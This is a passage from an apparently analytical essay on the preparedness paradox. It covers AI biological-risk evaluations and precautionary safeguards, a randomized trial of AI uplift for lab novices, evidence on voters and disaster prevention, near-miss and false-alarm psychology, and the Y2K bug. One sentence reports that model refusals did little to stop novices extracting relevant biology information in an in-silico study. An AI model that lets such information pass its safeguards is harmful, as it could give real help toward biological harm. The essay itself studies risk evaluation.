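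Journalists and readers found this hard to describe. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wrote of Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3" before explaining that the measure was precautionary. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article said they were confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one the company was treating as if it had. The likely misunderstanding here made the model sound more dangerous than the evidence showed. If Anthropic had later withdrawn the protections, people who had taken them to mean that the model could help make weapons could have called it a false alarm, although the company had never claimed that.

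OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company defined "High" capability in biology and chemistry as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but it treated the system as "High" and turned on the matching safeguards.

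One system card can contain more than one of these findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company is releasing it with the expanded biological safeguards used for Fable 5. Anthropic says the model did not improve on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these limit its ability to substitute for scarce experts. So the public should get no help with known weapons because the safeguards prevent it, and no help with novel weapons because the model isn't capable enough. If both hold, the outcome will look the same for both kinds of weapon, but removing the safeguards would bring back only the CB-1 danger.

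### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests cannot show whether AI helps an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that question. The experiment randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

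The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no instruction beyond safety and AI training. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five with only the internet (6.6 per cent) did so.

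We can conclude very little from a difference of one person. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For a tripling, the chance would have been about 75 per cent.

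After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction in success, no effect and more than a doubling, but a fivefold or tenfold increase is very unlikely. Under the model, the chance that AI helps at all is about 85 per cent.

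For the three core tasks alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with only the internet, as in the trial, that interval corresponds to about 45 to 155 successes with AI. Whether an extra 90 successes per 1,000 is tolerable depends on how many people would try and what they would do with a virus.

Other results also suggested a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A more skilled user might have got more out of the same models,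 so the result is not an upper limit on how much those models could help an attacker. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the participants' success doesn't show that they could have carried out the whole project alone.

### How people used the result

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is a little too strong, because the interval reaches 2.62. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no statistically significant advantage, then describes a positive trend.

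One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The co-author thinks they were right to do so, but warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world and should not be the only basis for policy.

Before the result was known, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, a ratio of 2.25. They were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but that ratio lies just inside the trial's interval for the core tasks, so the trial does not rule out the relative advantage they expected from AI.

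The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. Asked about a much worse result, forecasters thought that a fivefold advantage from AI in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that much besides a lack of laboratory skill keeps a novice from causing an epidemic.

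In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting, for the time being, AI models whose weights anyone can download. It argued that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risk. That is a defensible response to inconclusive evidence, because the agency did not conclude that the models were safe just because no danger had been shown. But the advice still favoured leaving the models unrestricted, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

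Negative results affect safeguards inside companies more directly. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 decision, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Such a policy is sensible because filters also block legitimate scientists, but it makes the quality of the negative result very important. The METR author recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

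### When should negative results lower concern?

Bayes' rule applies to an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability, just as it applies to years without a disaster. A negative result should lower concern more when the evaluation was more likely to detect a dangerous capability if the model had one.

Take an observer who thinks it equally likely that AI has no effect on novices' success and that it doubles their odds. Assume that a trial would wrongly report a benefit 5 per cent of the time if there were none. With a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling, one non-significant result should lower the observer's belief in it from 50 to about 40 per cent. If the alternative were a tripling of the odds, the same result would lower the belief to about 22 per cent. A trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, which is what Hong and colleagues had aimed for, would bring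 it down to about 10 per cent, and a second such trial with the same outcome to about 1 per cent. (This uses only the fact that the results were not significant, and assumes that the trials do not share a flaw.)

Two large trials could therefore do much to settle whether a given generation of models helps novices. They would have to include people who know how to use the models well, and researchers would need to repeat them as the models improve. METR's author suggests a trial every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading written biology test, and the author says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff.

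Not all the results so far are negative. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. AI gave the novices a substantial advantage. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several of the tests, and that the models' refusals did little to stop them from getting most of the relevant information. The two studies are compatible if AI is much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to work with their hands. Both tested AI by measuring how well people did with its help, and neither examined whether it could help a team of experts design something new.

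## Do people give credit for disasters that did not happen?

The argument that successful mitigation will look like proof of a false alarm depends on people overlooking prevention, taking the danger less seriously as a result, and then no longer supporting mitigation. Most research on these claims has used storms, floods and tornadoes, which happen often enough for researchers to compare many cases.

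### Disaster spending and votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the vote for the president's party at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood at each election, so in effect they tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after spending more than usual there.

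Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance alone. At 95 per cent confidence, the electoral effect of preparedness spending was at most about 15 per cent of that of a comparable increase in relief.

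Yet the preparedness spending seems to have worked. Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing it by 1 per cent over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending would save about $49 million in a single cycle, or $7.37 per dollar. Protection lasts longer than that, so they added the savings from later years, assuming that it loses 6 per cent of its value annually and discounting future savings at 4 per cent. This brought the total to about $15 saved per dollar spent.

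That often-repeated figure is uncertain. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report is compatible with anything from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and they note that the next project may save less if governments tackle the most urgent ones first. Even $3 would be a good return, though the policy won no votes.

Healy and Malhotra's results could simply reflect voters rewarding the party that sends them money, whatever they think about the danger. This is a simpler explanation than voters placing no value on preventing a flood. When Healy and Malhotra separated relief paid directly to individuals from relief that helped whole communities, such as clearing debris, only the direct payments won votes. Debris removal earned no more credit than a levee, even though the disaster had clearly happened. Almost all preparedness spending is collective too, with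 only 0.4 per cent going to individuals, so voters who reward direct payments would give it little credit.

Healy and Malhotra also found that projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes. This is evidence against the explanation that voters fail to reward a levee because a later president is in office when it holds. Larger projects, which people should notice more easily, won no more votes than small ones. The two researchers list as another possibility that people cannot see how much damage there would have been without the spending. This explanation is the closest to the preparedness paradox, but they report no test of it. They also had no data on news coverage.

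Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran in the late 1990s, may have been an exception. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, and the change in their vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 per cent higher in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways, but it is consistent with the idea that prevention can win votes once people know about it.

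### Voters who say they want prevention

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that the public is indifferent to prevention. It reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

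These opinions were fairly firm. Respondents who read only arguments for prevention rated prioritising it 80 out of 100 on average, while those who also read the case for relief rated it 72. When asked about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30 per cent of respondents brought up prevention and 33 per cent brought up relief.

Gilens and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

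This result can be consistent with the county results because the two studies measured different things. Every respondent knew what the imaginary governor had done because the survey described it. Real voters often do not know what a president has spent on flood control, and they hear much more about relief because it follows a disaster that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information may explain why voters did not reward prevention. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicize a levee, so voters still don't hear about it.

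Approving of an imaginary governor requires no sacrifice, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. Eleven of the 12 they found were referendums that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters passed nine of those 11 (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums over a similar period. The difference means little with so few cases. If prevention measures had the usual 75 per cent chance of passing, at least nine out of 11 would pass nearly half the time. Still, the results give no sign that voters dislike paying for prevention.

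Some of these votes came soon after a disaster, so they are limited evidence of how people vote when there has been no recent disaster. In January 2005 experts described the levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". According to Healy and Malhotra, large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote, after a campaign that cited Katrina on the ballot.

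Concern can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The polls are not strictly comparable, since people could give two answers in the first and apparently only one in the second, but that could hardly explain the whole drop. Residents may have decided that the danger had passed, or they may have thought that the repairs were being taken care of and that housing or crime now mattered more.

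### Lucky escapes

Experiments can test more directly whether a harmless outcome makes people take a danger less seriously. They draw on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. Suppose two managers skip the same safety check and, by chance, only one has an accident. Their decisions were equally bad, but most people would be inclined to blame only the manager who had the accident. The same bias can make a sensible precaution look wasteful when the danger doesn't arrive.

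If an employer cannot see how a manager made a decision, a good result is some evidence that the decision was good. Outcome bias occurs when people know what the manager did but still let luck change their opinion of it.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that participants rated managers whose projects escaped failure by chance as highly as managers whose projects had simply succeeded, and higher than managers whose projects had failed. In another experiment, all participants saw the same data on failures, but only some read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it tended to choose riskier options. They took the near misses as evidence that the danger was tolerable, though they could equally have taken them as evidence of how close they had come to failing.

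People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hypothetical situations, including a cruise and an oil rig threatened by a storm. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the later danger and took fewer precautions. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reversed and they became more willing to protect themselves. In a later summary, *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" near misses and the second "vulnerable" ones. A hurricane that weakens just before reaching a city can be either, depending on whether people remember the undamaged houses or the storm that was heading for them.

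Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise reported that in a related paper by the same three researchers, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane.

These experiments are the best evidence that harmless outcomes can make people complacent, but they do not quite test the preparedness paradox. Tinsley and colleagues limited the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute rescues, so the complacency they found followed good luck. Someone who hears that engineers prevented a disaster has an explanation for why it didn't happen that a lucky homeowner lacks, and might respond differently.

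It is also unclear how people's view of a risk changes when a disaster does not happen. Dillon believes that near misses mainly change how dangerous the event feels and how bad people expect its consequences to be, and have little effect on their estimate of its likelihood. The preparedness paradox is usually described as a change in that estimate. If Dillon is right, repeating the odds will not help much. She recommends also describing the harm that the event could have done. Organisations that collect reports of near misses could supply these descriptions.

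### When the warning comes and the storm does not

Tornado warnings offer a way to measure how much damage it would do if the public mistook an averted harm for a false alarm. A warning has no effect on the tornado itself, so when none appears, nobody can say that the warning prevented it.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows. Using casualty records from 1986 onwards and controlling for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

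This effect is large, and it was measured in deaths rather than survey answers. The most likely explanation is that people who have experienced many false alarms are slower to take shelter. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe people deciding whether to shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that their analysis did not account for.

Ignoring an unreliable warning can also be rational. If 70 of every 100 warnings are false, a new one means a 30 per cent chance of a tornado. If 85 are false, the chance is only 15 per cent, and some people will reasonably decide that sheltering is no longer worth the trouble. They may not be aware of making this calculation. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicts how residents respond to warnings, but not how common they think false alarms are. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm.

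Some evidence points the other way. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect among those who had evacuated unnecessarily and did not find one. The earlier evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

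The two findings can both be right. South Carolinians had experienced one unnecessary evacuation, while residents of some tornado areas had years of false alarms. Bertha also hit the next state, and people who saw the damage there had good reason to think the warning had been sensible. That suggests trust in warnings can survive one uneventful outcome fairly well, particularly if people can see that the danger was real elsewhere. A long series of false alarms is more likely to damage that trust.

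### The public as a thermostat

Support for prevention can also fall while people go on believing in the danger. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared public opinion to the device that switches off the heating once a room is warm enough. When a government spends more on something, fewer people say that it should spend more, and when it spends less, demand rises again. He found this pattern in American preferences for public spending. In its simplest form, the model is:

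R = P* − P

Here P is how much policy the public has, P* is how much it wants, and R is its demand for more. Suppose the public wants flood protection at level 8 out of 10 and the government provides level 3. Demand for more is 5. If the government raises protection to level 7, demand falls to 1. Fewer people will tell a pollster that they want more flood protection, though they think floods are as dangerous as before and still want level 8.

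The preparedness paradox changes P* instead. If ten dry years persuade people that floods were never a serious threat, they may want protection only at level 4. Protection is at 7, so R is −3, and they would like the government to cut protection. If pollsters ask only whether the government should do more about floods, they will find falling support in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, they have to ask how dangerous floods would be without the protection, or whether people want to keep the protection they have.

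If the government cut protection back to level 3, the public's reaction would also show whether its preference had changed. A public that still wanted level 8 would demand much more protection, as it did at the start, while one that now wanted level 4 would hardly object.

The two explanations also make opposite assumptions about what people know. The public can respond like a thermostat only if it notices that policy has changed, whereas the preparedness paradox is most likely where people have not noticed the protection. In a discussion for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argue that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responds to it. That may be true of large budgets, but it is less plausible for a levee project that neither the president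 nor the newspapers mentioned.

### Opinion during and after Covid-19

In 2021 Gilens and colleagues asked people whether the government had spent too little on pandemic preparations before Covid-19 arrived. Majorities agreed even in the groups most sceptical of prevention, including Trump voters and people who did not think it necessary to rely on experts. But these respondents were judging preparations that had failed to stop a disaster, so their answers do not show how they would have judged the spending if no pandemic had arrived.

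By the autumn of 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, support for spending more on disaster prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, and support for spending more on relief had fallen by 3 points. Respondents still favored prevention over relief when they had to choose, and they supported prevention about equally for natural disasters and disease outbreaks.

This modest decline may have occurred because people thought governments were now better prepared, because they worried more about taxes, or because some concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Spending preferences alone cannot distinguish these reasons, since any of them could lead a person to oppose more spending.

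An experiment could distinguish between these two explanations. Researchers could tell everyone about the same disease threat and the same low death toll, and tell a random half that an expensive vaccination campaign had come first. They would then ask both groups how many people the disease would have killed without a campaign, and whether the government should pay for one next time. If those who knew about the campaign still thought the disease was harmless, that would be direct evidence that successful prevention lowers perceived risk even when people know about it. If only the uninformed group thought so, the problem would be ignorance of the campaign, and publicity might solve it. None of the surveys and experiments described above makes this comparison, so the evidence for the central psychological claim is indirect.

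### From storms to a harm that has never occurred

The findings bear on different parts of the argument:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra on elections | Prevention earns politicians little support, for reasons that may have nothing to do with disbelief in the danger. |
| Gilens and colleagues on surveys and referendums | People value prevention when they know about it, so the trouble may lie in their not seeing it. |
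| Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin on near misses | A harmless outcome can lower people's sense of danger, at least when luck caused it. |
| Simmons and Sutter on tornadoes | Repeated false alarms may weaken protection and let more harm through. |
| Wlezien on the thermostat | Support for doing more can fall without any change in how dangerous people think the problem is. |

All of this concerns hazards that people know to be real. Someone in Oklahoma who ignores a tornado siren still believes in tornadoes and only doubts that one is coming that afternoon. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so repeated warnings of one could lead people to doubt that the danger exists at all. That would make the cry-wolf effect stronger for AI than for storms, although nobody has measured this. South Carolinians could also see from the damage in North Carolina that Bertha had been a real threat, and a worldwide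 risk may offer no such comparison.

The near-miss experiments apply only partly to AI. If people become complacent about hurricanes after an escape, they could well do the same after an AI system comes close to causing serious harm, and whether they think "nothing happened" or "it almost happened" should matter at least as much as it does for hurricanes. But complacency about AI is harder to call a mistake. Scientists can use long records to estimate how often hurricanes strike, and one lucky escape should barely change the estimate. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so years without a catastrophe are legitimate, though often weak, evidence that the risk is lower than people feared.

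The voting evidence applies best to harms that would leave a government in place to help the victims. Voters can reward a politician for providing relief after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and the politician may prefer to wait for that chance. The evidence applies less well to human extinction, because there would be no relief and no later election.

It is also uncertain whether voters would pay to prevent a kind of disaster they have never seen. Californians voted for levees after Katrina, and Americans accepted much stricter airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases, they had already seen the kind of disaster they were trying to prevent.

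## Was the millennium bug a danger averted or an overreaction?

In the late 1990s governments and companies paid to prevent a kind of disaster that nobody had ever seen. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year. In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) gives the example of a program working out the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it would subtract 50 from 99 and correctly get 49, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Loeb explains that a system might then carry on despite the error, fill its database with wrong figures or stop working, and that people could rarely predict which.

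Nobody knows what the repairs cost. Most of the estimates below come from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The figure for private organisations comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded to coordinate the work of national governments.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
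| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about 100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150 to 225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | 200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 billion |
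| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 billion |

Estimates of spending on the millennium bug in the United States differ by more than a factor of two, partly because organisations had no agreed way of counting it. Some of the money went on new computers that they would have bought anyway a few years later.

### What the tests and the failures showed

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) describes what happened when people set their computers' clocks forward. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the time clocks that recorded workers' hours failed. A Swedish nuclear operator ran the same test in 1998, expecting nothing unusual, and the computers shut down the reactor. The British defence ministry discovered that the bug would have disabled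 its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles.

Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte & Touche's international work on the bug, so he knew the evidence well but also had a stake in the work having been worthwhile. Some of his examples suggest a smaller danger than others. The food company Kraft had to check 832 controllers in its factories to find about three with a year 2000 problem, any of which could have stopped a production line. About 83 of the controllers used dates at all, and 4 per cent of those had the problem.

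A related fault, involving leap years rather than two-digit dates, gave people a rare chance to see what would have happened without a warning. On 31 December 1996, the control system at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of the year and shut down, which damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand, which saved millions of dollars.

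The most reliable repair was to widen every year to four digits, which meant changing every program and file that shared the data. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and had the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the fault until 2020. Other companies replaced whole systems, sometimes in a hurry. Repairs could also cause failures, as when a faulty one left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the turn of the year.

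Some systems still failed in January 2000. About 900 families in South Korea lost their heating, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. Thomas took much of his list of failures from news reports and websites, so it calls for some caution. It includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the original news page for these has disappeared. The Senate committee's examples include only one nuclear plant abroad, and its problems did not affect safety.

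The most serious failure Thomas describes happened in Britain, where software used in nine hospitals began to get pregnant women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000. More than 150 women received incorrect test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

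### The places that did little

The economist John Quiggin accepts in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but argues that most of the money was wasted. He had said much the same in the Australian press before 1 January 2000, so he too had a reputation to defend.

His main evidence comes from countries and firms that did little. Italy's official body for the bug first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Most of eastern Europe ignored the problem. A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments began withdrawing embassy staff from some unprepared countries. None of these places suffered serious disruption. Small firms and schools that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few problems.

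The strongest argument for overreaction is that countries that had supposedly made too few repairs also had little disruption, whereas a real danger should do more damage where protection is missing. Forecasts of chaos in well-prepared countries assumed that nobody would make repairs, so the lack of disruption there in January 2000 could not refute them. But the travel warnings were about those supposedly unprepared countries, and they were wrong. The Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

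Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure in a critical system, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But even if three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was therefore compatible with about six in 2000, though hardly with hundreds. This assumes that failures were independent and that Gartner's estimate of their timing was right.

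The biggest known overestimate concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate committee. A British government report had counted about seven billion embedded systems worldwide, so the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000.

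Quiggin blames incentives for much of the excess. A manager who proposed waiting to see what broke would get little credit for the savings, and might be blamed or sued if something went wrong. It was safer to propose checking everything, because if nothing happened, the manager could say the checks had worked. Stuart Umpleby recounts that the head of a large British repair project privately expected small effects but did not tell senior managers, because he needed their support. This is a reason to give less weight to warnings from people whose projects depended on them, though it does not mean the warnings were false.

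Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, noted that few people debated whether the money had been well spent once the date had passed, and that the most common defence of the spending was that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side". They described the repairs as an example of the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible danger before science has established how large it is.

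### Why did the late starters cope?

One explanation is that the countries that started late benefited from work done elsewhere. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies because programmers developed tools that corrected dates automatically. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, early testing had also shown that serious faults were rare in equipment such as power plants and lifts, so late starters did not have to repeat the search. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports more direct help from Motorola, which paid for overtime support for paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year.

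Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other people's work, then checking every device was never essential, and Australia could have waited too. In hindsight he is probably right about Australia. But somebody had to build the tools and test the power plants, and in 1996 anyone planning repairs had reason to think that waiting would raise the cost. Outside help also explains less about programs that firms had written themselves, since no supplier could correct them.

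Countries with fewer computers also had less to repair. Thomas quotes figures from the center that use telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy therefore did not neglect the problem, since it spent about half as much per line as the United States.

However, those figures cover only 1999, when Italy was just getting started and American companies had been at work for years. Dividing the International Data Corporation's total of $134 billion by the same 172 million American lines gives about $780 per line, eight times the Italian figure. Any earlier spending in Italy would narrow that gap, but lower dependence on computers is unlikely to explain all of it. Quiggin calls that explanation "absurd" for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere.

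Many organisations simply repaired systems when they broke. In surveys before the new year, more than 70 per cent of American companies said they had already had date failures, and the public had heard about almost none of them. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, concluded that most such problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin takes this as an admission that "fix on failure" would have been enough for most systems.

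Repair after failure worked well at British airfields, where the systems that report runway visibility shut down at 4 a.m. on 1 January after a date mismatch. Engineers soon had them running again, but they did so in fine weather, when nobody was flying. This approach also depends on someone noticing the failure. The hospitals' wrong test results looked like ordinary ones, so nobody noticed the error until it was too late for some of the women.

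There were also more incidents abroad than official reports showed. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported none to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many there. Late starters may therefore have had more small failures than anyone counted, though they could not have hidden a national power cut.

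### How much of the danger was real?

The fault certainly existed and would have caused many failures if nobody had repaired it. The tests show this, and so do the failures in systems that the repairs missed.

Whether the millennium bug threatened catastrophe depends on which alternative we compare with what happened. The International Y2K Cooperation Center argued that an unaddressed bug would have caused serious economic harm around the world. That is plausible if nobody had ever repaired anything, but companies do fix computers that have stopped working, so more realistically they would have made fewer repairs before midnight and more afterwards. Some banks, hospitals and government payment systems would then probably have suffered serious disruption. A general collapse was very unlikely, given how few embedded chips were faulty and how well Italy managed. Thomas himself concedes that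 people exaggerated the threat somewhat, and that systems depended on one another less tightly than they had feared.

By late 1999, many officials did not expect a catastrophe. From September, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions, if any. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

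The spending on critical systems was probably proportionate, and the two sides are closer on this than their reputations suggest. In the comments on *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin agreed that the repairs had been a success in large organisations whose essential systems relied on correct dates. His own experience was on the board of a government body that had no such systems but was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

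People still disagree about the huge number of ordinary business programs that fell between the missile systems and the microwaves. One commenter asked Quiggin to imagine the cost and the lawsuits if financial institutions had miscalculated capital gains tax. Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and people mostly correct them afterwards. A proper evaluation might have settled the matter, but Australia, which officially spent A$12 billion, produced only a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits.

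The Senate committee judged the American spending necessary, based on what experts had told it in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair defence of decisions made when the estimates for embedded chips were thousands of times too high, but it does not show that the money was well spent. A good deal of it probably was not, though nobody can say how much.

### How people remembered it

Within a week of the date change, some people were claiming that computer consultants had invented the bug. Keith Rankin answered them in his column *Y2K: the Benefits exceeded the Costs*, dated 6 January 2000. On 16 January, Wood (2000) offered the failed forecasts as "comforting thoughts" for anyone worried by experts' other predictions.

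Writers soon used the bug to argue against environmental warnings. Times Higher Education's *Time to speak up against the doom merchants* placed the bug's failure to appear alongside decades of predictions about pollution and global warming. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, complained that self-described climate sceptics had mostly gone along with everyone else before 2000, then made scepticism about the bug a staple of their rhetoric as soon as the date passed. A host of the podcast You're Wrong About observed that when one person in a climate argument calls the bug a hoax, someone else will call it a problem that people came together to fix.

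There is much less evidence that the memory changed technology policy. In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure from computer failures and attacks, and Loeb notes that the commission behind it had cited the millennium bug as an example. The directive was a response to the danger before anyone knew the outcome. The Senate committee hoped that the lessons would carry over to computer security. Its job was finished when it disbanded, on the day it published its final report, so the disbanding is not a sign of complacency.

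Thomas argued in 2017 that little had changed. Companies still put low cost and speed ahead of reliable software, many systems depended on the same satellite signals for navigation and timing, and governments had become less willing to regulate. He suggests that this may be partly because the repairs were so successful. That is possible, but competition and the cost of careful engineering could have had the same effect. He does not try to separate these causes, so the effect of the repairs' success on policy remains a guess, although the effect on later arguments is well documented.

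### The bug in arguments about AI

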